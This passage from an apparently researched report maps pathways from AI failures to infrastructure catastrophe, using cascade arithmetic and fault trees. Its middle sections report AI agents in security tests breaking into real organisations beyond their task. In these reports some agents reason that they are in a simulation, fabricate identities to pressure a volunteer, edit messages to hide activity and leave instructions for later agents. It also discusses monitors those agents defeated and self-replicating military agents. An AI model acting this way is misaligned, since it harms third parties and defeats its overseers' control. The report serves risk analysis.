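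Booz Allen, which also sells security services, went beyond planning and tested whether AI models could carry out attacks. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. This is stronger evidence than a plan, but moving laboratory equipment does not show that the models could disable a waterworks.

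### A weapon that a state releases

A government might want an AI agent that plans and carries out an entire cyberattack without human direction. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that losing control of such a weapon is a credible route to catastrophe. There was no public evidence that any state had deployed one, so they base their argument on the claims that states can build one and will want to, and that nobody could then be sure of getting rid of it.

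To assess feasibility, Dubber and Lazar go through the seven stages into which security analysts often divide a cyberattack, from gathering information to achieving the final aim. They find that specialised AI tools could already perform the first six with little or no help. The last was harder because the agent has to decide for itself what to do in an untidy real network. They thought the remaining work was mostly to join the tools together, which they considered far easier than building a superintelligence. Later results support this part of their argument. They imagined a planning module directing several specialised ones, but a year later single general-purpose models were completing AISI's ranges from first foothold to final goal.

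They argue that a military agent would probably be designed to attack electricity, fuel and water systems, because states threaten one another's infrastructure as a form of coercion. It might also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically after an enemy has destroyed the government or cut it off, which could appeal to smaller states without nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push governments to field agents they hadn't properly tested.

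This is less convincing because coercion works best when a state can offer to call off the attack, and a state can't make that offer if it can't recall the agent. The agent could also damage the networks of the state that released it. Dubber and Lazar mention that nuclear powers seem to agree on keeping AI out of launch decisions, which suggests that governments can recognise this sort of danger. A government could still lose such a weapon by accident. The NSA lost control of its hacking tools when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them, and other attackers soon began using them.

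An agent's ability to spread matters most for catastrophe. An uncontrolled armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a program can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that keeps copies on many networks, divides its model between machines in different countries, and replaces whatever defenders remove. Eliminating it might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. They concede that a model divided this way would run slowly over unreliable connections, but they consider this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

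They also answer two technical objections. The first is that autonomous systems are too brittle. They reply that two computer worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt. The second is that copying a large model would attract attention. They reply that several known breaches moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed, and that the agent could keep full copies only where there is spare computing power and leave tiny programs elsewhere.

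These replies are in tension. The worms were only a few hundred kilobytes, which made them easy to spread. If only large, well-equipped computers can hold a full copy of the agent, defenders have far fewer places to search, and the tiny programs elsewhere lose most of their intelligence once those copies are gone. Such an agent might be very hard to remove but still easier to weaken than Dubber and Lazar suggest.

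Their pathway is also missing its last few steps, so an analyst could map it today only up to that point. Their one worked example is an operation against an election authority that ends with the loss of voter records. They expect the catastrophe to happen in infrastructure, but they don't explain in comparable detail how an agent would cut off a region's water for long enough to kill people. The catastrophes they have in mind start at around the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whereas the worms caused a large financial loss.

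Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would work, because states can hide such programs and would have to reveal their secrets to prove they had none. They recommend instead that governments keep these weapons away from proxies, that researchers be careful about what they publish, and that defenders develop AI to detect and disable hostile agents. For utilities, they recommend dividing networks into separate segments and keeping manual controls and non-digital backups. Those measures would also limit criminals, and the need for them may be growing. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the security company Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running an open-source AI agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own, about twice as many as a month before. It notes that the count is of observed servers, not confirmed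 attacks.

### Intrusions that nobody intended

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. The research institute ORF Middle East calls it the first reported case of its kind. According to the programmer Willison (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

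In September, Anthropic published a longer account that added a fourth incident. In all four, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the business's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task.

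In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation after further experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

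Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This common-mode failure matters for mapping barriers because the same fault caused the intrusion and would have defeated the check on it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

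AISI also had an incident that month, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge, in ten of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A security alert exposed the activity three days after it began.

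Anthropic found no concealment and no cooperation between agents in its four cases. AISI found signs of both. One agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless when someone challenged it, and another left instructions that later agents found and used. The testers had switched off safeguards and, through a faulty prompt, told some agents that the task had no legitimate solution, so the rate of one run in five for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in an office. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where the intended solution was available.

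None of these intrusions reached a utility. An accidental intrusion could still disrupt one, even though an agent looking for a hidden file has no reason to stop a pump. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic can upset industrial systems and that even a failed attack might disrupt them. Most of the barriers on this pathway are in the laboratory, outside the water company's control. The tester can isolate the environment, set a task that has a solution and watch the run live.

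### From a simulation to physical harm

Successful runs on cyber ranges usually start with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. At the Mexican utility, the intruders got into the office network but couldn't reach the industrial one, so the separation between the two worked as a barrier. Other operators have removed that barrier by connecting controllers directly to the internet, which makes results from ranges that grant initial access more realistic for them.

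An attacker also needs to understand the plant. Someone who can take over an office computer may not know which pump setting would drain a reservoir. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to attack industrial systems have long protected utilities by discouraging many hackers. Experts interviewed for the article think AI is dramatically lowering this barrier, although it also helps defenders find weaknesses. One expert quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that AI can absorb technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. The Frenos models received information about their targets, so that study doesn't show how much they could have found on their own.

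Attackers can cause some physical harm with little knowledge. In October 2026, attackers sabotaged refrigeration at around 700 French shops, causing heavy food losses and at least 15 fires. France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The same hackers targeted several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption. Nobody has shown that AI played a part. IntelFusions reports that a group probably connected to the unit has been setting up AI tools on its own servers, but Recorded Future's researchers have not independently tied that group to the French attack.

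Fires broke out at 15 of 700 sites, or about one in 50, and it is unclear what prevented them at the rest. Safety systems may have helped, or the attackers may have been trying only to spoil food. Cyber ranges seldom answer this kind of question because most exercises on them end when the attacker controls a computer. A test that leaves out a plant's fixed mechanical limits will overstate the damage, but a protective device that takes its settings from the network is a much weaker barrier than those limits.

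The other large omission is active defenders. AISI's first two ranges had none, and Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human defenders. Some evidence suggests that defenders would make a difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found in June that agents varied greatly from run to run and left warning signals when they faced defences. Irregular's September results also suggest this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52 percent on evasion, almost the same as its predecessor's score.

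Warning signals help only if operators monitor for them, and fewer than 10 percent of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring in place, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises figures from Dragos. In 30 percent of the cases Dragos responded to in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch that something was wrong, and most of those operators had never recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. A simulation without defenders therefore represents such operators' networks fairly well.

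If every earlier barrier fails, how long the disruption lasts depends on whether staff can run the plant without computers. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (cited in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

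## When does a local failure become a catastrophe?

The bad update from the first section could leave a second town without water in two ways. The town might use the same forecasting system and receive the same update, or it might buy its water from the first company. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the first common-mode failure and the second propagation through dependencies, which engineers call a *cascade*. The two can happen together, but services that fail at the same time have not necessarily caused one another to fail.

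The right safeguard depends on the type of failure. A pipe between the two towns would help if one town's pumps broke, because the other town could supply it with water, but it would be useless if the same update had slowed the pumps in both. The towns would be better protected against such a common-mode failure if they used different systems or installed the update a week apart.

Average losses can hide the risk of many failures at once. Suppose ten towns each have a one in 100 chance of losing their water in a given year. An average of 0.1 towns lose water each year, however the failures are related. But the chance that all ten lose water in the same year is one in 10<sup>20</sup> if the failures are independent, and one in 100 if the only cause is a flaw in shared software that affects every town at once.

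Sienicki and Sienicki set out a longer chain from a local failure to the worst outcomes. A hazard involving AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to intervene fail. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows, and then people fail to preserve or restore what they need to recover. Some pathways skip stages or pass through several at once. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that an AI system can stop a pump is little evidence of whether a country could get its pumps running again.

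Two of their points explain why intervention might fail even in a country with plenty of engineers and spare parts. The first is feedback. If the telephones fail, repair crews can't coordinate, so the telephones stay out for longer. The second is that safeguards which look separate may rely on the same thing. A waterworks and a telephone exchange may each have a backup generator, but both generators may depend on the same fuel lorry. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for any of this, and they don't claim that cascades are more likely than a single failure that does widespread damage directly.

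### The arithmetic of cascades

Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *r* failures in the next round and *r*<sup>2</sup> in the round after that. If *r* is below 1, the total, 1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + …, is 1/(1 − *r*).

| Further failures caused by each failure (*r*) | Average total, including the first | Share of cascades that stop at one or two failures |
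|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% |

The last column assumes that further failures occur randomly and independently (a Poisson distribution). When *r* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade becomes ten times as large, but about half of all cascades still stop at one or two failures. A few enormous cascades account for the increase. An operator who has seen only small failures therefore can't easily tell whether *r* is 0.9 or 0.99.

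If *r* reaches 1, the average cascade size has no limit, and a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. Many cascades still end early on their own, including about 82 percent of them at *r* = 1.1.

The formula also shows that reducing spread helps most when *r* is close to 1. Reducing *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average total from 10 to 5, the same effect as preventing half of the initial failures. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

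In practice, *r* changes with conditions. A grid's *r* may be 0.3 on a spring morning, when there is spare capacity, and close to 1 on the hottest evening of the year. The value can also rise during a cascade, as the remaining lines take on the load of failed ones.

### Networks that need each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied a mathematical model of two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each station is paired with one computer, and each works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main group in its own network.

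The researchers remove some stations at random, and the computers paired with them stop too. The removals cut some of the remaining stations off from the main group, so those stations and their paired computers also stop. Losing those computers isolates others, which disables more stations, and the failures pass back and forth until no more stations or computers stop.

The results depend on how many links each station or computer has within its own network. With an average of four, a single network declines gradually and stops working as a whole only after losing 75 percent of its members. The linked pair collapses after losing about 39 percent, when the working share of each network drops from about 31 percent to almost zero. The same initial damage to a single network would leave about 54 percent of its members working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field,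 also describes abrupt collapse as the difference between interdependent and isolated networks.

In the model, Buldyrev and colleagues also found that linked networks are more fragile if they have hubs, which are members with very many links. A few hubs help a single network withstand random failures, because a random failure will probably hit something less important. In a linked pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other network and stop when that partner does. For a given average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more members with only one or two links, which are easy to cut off.

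This is good evidence that mutual dependence can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse, but it is not a reliable guide to where a real grid would collapse. Every member of the model has exactly one partner and no backup, while real power stations have batteries, manual controls and more than one communications line. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that applying the result to real infrastructure requires evidence about that infrastructure's dependencies and protections.

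Even for a single power grid, a map of connections can mislead. When a line fails, electricity redistributes across the whole grid according to the laws of physics, and may overload a line far away while leaving a neighbouring one empty. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters by simulating failures in a standard test grid and in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared two measures based only on connections with the size of the blackout in a model of power flow.

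Targeted damage was worse than random damage by all three measures, but which substations mattered most depended on the measure. Across the simulations, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.477, so lost connections accounted for only about 23 percent of the variation in blackout size. Many failures that removed less than a tenth of the grid's connections still caused very large blackouts.

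In the power-flow model, losing ten lightly used substations caused an average blackout of 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for ten chosen at random and 72 percent for the ten carrying the most power. An earlier study had argued that losing lightly used substations could do disproportionate harm, and this conclusion drew attention from governments and the press. A government that followed the earlier study would have spent money protecting the wrong substations.

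Hines and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also a simplification. Like similar models, it holds voltage constant and calculates how power flows. Yet the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, was a voltage failure.

### Half a minute in Spain

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, describes "a local issue that escalated very quickly". It does not list AI among the causes.

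The cascade on the Iberian grid began at 12:32:57, when generators in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage is too high. But many of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and made the next more likely. Two seconds after the third disconnection, the grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe and collapsed moments later.

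Several barriers failed, for different reasons. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid had that morning passed its standard security test, which checks whether it can survive the loss of any single component. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but staff had to connect it by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of its capacity was in use. The automatic emergency plans did cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand, which helps when a grid has too little power but could not stop the voltage from rising.

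One successful intervention contributed to the failure. In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France calmed two episodes of unstable swings in the grid. Their measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. An event tree that recorded this barrier only as a success would omit its effect on the next barrier.

The blackout was a cascade that included a common-mode failure. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid, so a rise in voltage could disconnect a large number of them at nearly the same time. Correcting those settings would have helped, even though no single generator was important enough to cause the blackout.

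The last barrier, between Spain and its neighbours, worked. Protective devices disconnected the lines to France, where only a small area near the border briefly lost power. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

### One update, and one bad week

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was much closer to a pure common-mode failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. No computer had to infect or overload another, because each had received the same file. They would have crashed together even if *r* in the cascade formula had been zero among them. The crashes then caused cascades in other systems, as airlines could not schedule crews and hospitals postponed appointments.

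CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet installed it. The withdrawal did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. A phased release would have been a better barrier, because the company would have learned of the fault from the first thousand crashes, before the update reached millions more computers.

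The outages of November 2026 are harder to classify. Between November 11 and 17, failures affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the FAA's failure grounded flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack.

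The stated causes differ. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had helped find the month before in PHP, a programming language used across the web. Some systems did not restart properly after the repairs.

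That rush is the most plausible common cause, because it made many organisations change their systems at once. But it can't explain the whole cluster, because Microsoft's fix began before the PHP alert. Nobody has publicly connected the alert to the failures at the airlines or the bank, either.

Coincidence is a serious alternative, but how plausible it is depends on how common such outages are. If large outages were independent and averaged one a week, seven or more would occur in the same week about once in 230 years. If they averaged three a week, it would happen about every seven months. It also depends on which outages people count. A sign-in problem at a hotel chain gets little attention in a quiet week, but after a national grounding of flights it looks like part of a pattern. An analyst who claims a cascade should be able to name the dependency that carried the failure from one organisation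 to the next, and so far nobody has done so for this week.

### Why duration matters so much

The Iberian grid collapsed in about half a minute and took most of a day to rebuild. Power stations usually need electricity to start, so operators must begin with the few that can start without it, or draw power from a neighbouring grid. A preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025) shows that operators used both methods. A line from France was live again within 11 minutes, and one from Morocco within about half an hour. In Portugal, two power stations designed to start without outside power succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Operators finished restoring the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 and the Spanish one at around 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95 percent of demand was restored by 07:00.

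Restoration therefore belongs on a map of pathways as a separate barrier. The connection with France first kept the blackout from spreading and then shortened it. If the whole continent had lost power, Spain would have had no powered neighbour there to help it restart.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compares recorded deaths with the number its statistical model predicted for a normal week. It estimates 167 additional deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 additional deaths in Spain, but its range includes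 zero.

Both ranges are wide, and Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week, possibly because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. The choice of count still matters for the thresholds in the first section, because 167 deaths is well above California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while eight is well below it. Both counts are far below the several million deaths that Koessler and Schuett give as an example of catastrophic harm, even though the blackout covered a region of about 55 million people.

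Duration is one of the main reasons a local failure becomes a catastrophe. Four of the eight official deaths involved dangers such as fires and fumes from improvised light, heat or power, which can kill on the first evening. Other dangers arrive later. A hospital with fuel for 48 hours may keep its intensive care unit running through a blackout of ten or forty hours, but not one of sixty. If the region's hospitals have similar reserves, deaths could rise steeply on the third day. Water pumps, home medical equipment and refrigerated medicines also last only a limited time without mains power, so harm can grow much faster than the length of the blackout.

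The Iberian data fit this reasoning but can't confirm it, because Konstantinoudis and Riou lacked detailed restoration times for each region and couldn't test whether longer outages killed more people. Weather also matters, and they suggest that mild conditions kept the toll down. During the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, non-accidental deaths rose by 25 percent and accidental deaths more than doubled. After a typhoon cut power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11 percent over three days. An analyst should therefore ask how long a service could be down in the worst season, and whether its backups would all run out at about the same time.

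### Slow decline before a sudden collapse

Every example so far has begun with an event at a specific time. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that catastrophe could also build up over years. Under the usual, "decisive" hypothesis, a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse.

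For infrastructure, this means a slow rise in *r*. The water company's experienced operators retire, its supplier's competitors go out of business, and residents stop believing emergency messages after too many convincing fakes. None of these changes interrupts the water supply, but if a pump then fails, the company has fewer people who can repair it, no other supplier, and trouble telling residents what to do. Investigators might name the pump failure as the initiating event, although the same fault would have been only a nuisance ten years earlier.

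The argument's weakness is that societies also repair themselves. Companies train new staff, regulators respond to scandals, and people learn which messages to trust. Damage accumulates only if it outpaces these repairs, and Kasirzadeh does not settle how to set the thresholds beyond which a society becomes fragile. Without those thresholds, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

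The accumulative account is still useful for mapping because it concerns the condition of barriers in the periods between incidents. An analyst who added the results of manual drills to the map every year would see a decline while there was still time to reverse it. This would be worth doing even if the final collapse Kasirzadeh describes never came.

### Why most failures stay local

Infrastructure fails often, but the failures are usually fixed because operators build in spare capacity, protective devices isolate faults, and crews know how to restore service. Even the severe cases above were contained or reversed. The Iberian blackout stopped near the French border, flights resumed after November's grounding, and CrowdStrike's customers got their computers working again. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people have also recovered from much larger disasters, although that doesn't guarantee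 recovery from the next one.

This record is a strong reason to doubt any pathway from one faulty AI system to national collapse that doesn't include a reason for each barrier to fail. It also makes local protections worthwhile, since they will mostly prevent ordinary problems.

The record of past incidents is weaker evidence about the largest failures. As the table of cascades shows, a system can produce mostly small incidents and still be close to a very large one. Hines and colleagues note that cascading failures and hurricanes cause the largest blackouts, and that cascades contribute disproportionately to the overall risk. Past recoveries also relied on help from places that were still working, as when France sent power to Spain. If the same AI model were widely used, a single fault could disable the control rooms on both sides of the border and remove some of that help.

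## How do event trees and fault trees list pathways?

The simplest way to write down a pathway is as a chain from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. Chin does this for six catastrophic risks. In the chain for cyber offence, the hazard is an AI model that can carry out cyberattacks, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and more international conflict. A flowchart shows the steps in between, in which a developer builds and releases the model and a malicious person uses it against one target or another. Chin treats the model's ability as a hazard, although the same ability can help defenders.

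Even a chain this short shows where people could intervene. Developers can limit what the model can do, and possible targets can strengthen their defences and prepare to limit the damage from a successful attack. A water company can do only the last two. The best places to intervene differ for other risks. In Chin's chain for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that does many kinds of work well, which most people want, so most of the measures have to come later, as society adopts it. For sudden loss of control, Chin puts most of the measures during development, before the dangerous model exists.

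The form suits some risks badly. Chin says that any event could trigger the geopolitical risk, and that environmental harm builds up without a single triggering event. Chin also draws only one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities. For infrastructure, the main drawback of a simple chain is that it shows only one path. It leaves out what happens when a barrier works, and it can't distinguish failures that cause harm on their own from those that cause harm only in combination.

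### Event trees

An *event tree* starts from an initiating event and splits at each barrier into two branches, one for success and one for failure. In an invented example, a regional grid company uses an AI assistant to advise its operators. The assistant has a 20 percent chance of giving unsafe advice in any year. Operators accept such advice 10 percent of the time. When they do, the automatic protection fails 2 percent of the time, and the region blacks out. After a blackout, restoration has a 10 percent chance of taking more than three days.

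| Operator | Automatic protection | Restoration | Result | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the advice | Not needed | Not needed | No outage | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Accepts it | Works | Not needed | No outage | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.0196 |
| Accepts it | Fails | Three days or less | Shorter outage | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.00036 |
| Accepts it | Fails | More than three days | Long outage | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004 |

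Three barriers with two results each could combine in eight ways, but this tree has only four endings because a branch stops once a barrier has worked. The probabilities of the four endings add up to 0.2, the chance of the initiating event, as they should if the arithmetic is right.

Every probability after the first depends on what has already happened. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of a fuel leak that causes an explosion. The analyst needs the chance of a leak, the chance that a leak is large enough to cause an explosion, and the chance that a leak of that size ignites. In the grid example, the 10 percent is the chance that the operator accepts advice *that is unsafe*. The same operator might accept 95 percent of all the assistant's advice, since nearly all of it is good. An analyst who mistakenly used that figure from the company's records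 would overestimate the probability of the long outage by a factor of 9.5.

An event tree has one initiating event, so a route that starts with a different event needs its own tree. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that an intruder using AI reaches the grid's control network. Safety limits independent of that network then fail 10 percent of the time, and restoration is slow 10 percent of the time, as before. The yearly probabilities are 0.045 for an intrusion with no outage, 0.0045 for one with a shorter outage and 0.0005 for one with a long outage.

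Across the two trees, shorter outages are nine times as likely as long ones. The grid company would want to know this, because its staff will mostly face shorter outages. A government concerned only with the long outage needs a diagram that starts with that outage.

### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works back to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, according to *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024). The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) compares the analyst to Sherlock Holmes, who starts from the evidence and reconstructs the events that led to the crime. The analyst asks what could have directly caused the top event, then what could have caused each of those, and stops at *basic events*, which need no further explanation for the analysis's purpose.

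The handbook warns that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. As an example of good choices, it describes the analysis of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Analysts drew only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch, and found that working through them meant examining the whole system. For the invented region, "AI harms the grid" would be too general, but "a regional outage lasting more than three days" is specific enough to work with.

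*Gates* connect each event to the ones below it. At an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The two routes to a long outage then fit into one tree:

- Regional outage lasting more than three days (AND)
  - Restoration is slow: R = 0.1
  - The region loses power (OR)
    - Through the assistant (AND)
      - The assistant gives unsafe advice in a year: A = 0.2
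      - The operator accepts it: B = 0.1
      - Automatic protection fails: C = 0.02
    - Through an intruder (AND)
      - An AI-assisted intruder reaches the control network in a year: D = 0.05
      - Independent safety limits fail: E = 0.1

Choosing the wrong gate can change which pathways a tree lists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It suggests branches for convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Without brackets, this could mean that amplification alone is enough to destabilise an election, or that it is enough only if there are convincing fakes to amplify. A government that followed the first reading might regulate recommendation algorithms first,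 but under the second it would have an equally good reason to start with the fakes.

### From the tree to a list

Engineers turn a fault tree into a list of pathways with a little algebra, writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition. If T is the long outage, the tree above is:

T = R · (A · B · C + D · E)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

T = A · B · C · R + D · E · R

Each term is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event but wouldn't be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, {A, B, C, R} and {D, E, R}. The combination {A, B, C, D, R} would also cause a long outage, but it isn't minimal because the outage would happen without D. NASA points out that trees that look different can reduce to the same minimal cut sets, so two analysts can draw different trees and both be right.

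The list is useful even without probabilities. A cut set with only one event means that a single failure is enough, and NASA recommends looking at those sets first. This tree has none, although slow restoration is in both of its sets. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) adds that small cut sets generally indicate vulnerabilities, since fewer things have to go wrong. By that rule, the set with the intruder deserves attention before the set with the assistant. But size is only a rough guide, because the smaller set would be the less likely of the two if intruders reached the control network once in a thousand years.

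The same tree also shows how to prevent the outage. *BFL* (2022), a paper on the logic of fault trees, defines a *minimal path set* as a set of events, with no unnecessary members, that guarantees safety if none of them happens. This tree has seven. One contains only slow restoration, and the other six each combine one of A, B and C with one of D and E. A company with a perfect assistant would therefore still be exposed to the intruder, but it would be protected on both routes if it could always restore power within three days.

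If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of their probabilities:

- {A, B, C, R}: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004
- {D, E, R}: 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The total is about 0.00054 long outages a year, or one in roughly 1,850 years, and the intruder accounts for about 93 percent of it. A country with 50 such regions could expect a long outage about every 37 years on average.

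Adding the two figures double-counts the years in which both routes succeed. Correcting for this subtracts only 0.0000002, which gives an exact answer of 0.0005398. NASA considers simple addition accurate enough when the probabilities are small, and advises a more exact method if the total exceeds 0.1.

Analysts often use both kinds of tree together. An event tree sets out the order in which the barriers come into play, and a fault tree can show why one of them might fail. For example, "automatic protection fails" could be the top event of a fault tree, with causes such as a wrong setting or a broken sensor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends a similar combination for AI, in which analysts work forwards from an AI system to explore harms that nobody has seen yet, and backwards from real cases of harm to keep the analysis realistic.

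### A fault tree for superintelligence

The best-known fault tree for an AI catastrophe is in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), and it covers a far larger outcome than a regional outage. The paper is about AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In its scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The seed AI's successors become increasingly intelligent, in a process called a *takeoff*, until one or more could dominate the world and use that power to cause a global catastrophe.

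The top event requires a superintelligence to gain this power AND to act unsafely. Each half has three conditions, and all six must hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe, but nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible. Barrett and Baum also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI this powerful could not be deterred. If Bostrom is right, most of the practical protection has to come from deciding not to build a seed AI, from containing the AI or from giving it safe goals.

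Further layers break some of these conditions down. People could create a seed AI by using a new design, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way. Emulation has an AND gate because it requires three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital form and running the simulation. Several parts of the tree have an "other" branch for possibilities that nobody has identified. These branches show where the tree may be incomplete, but an analyst can't propose a specific barrier for a pathway with no description.

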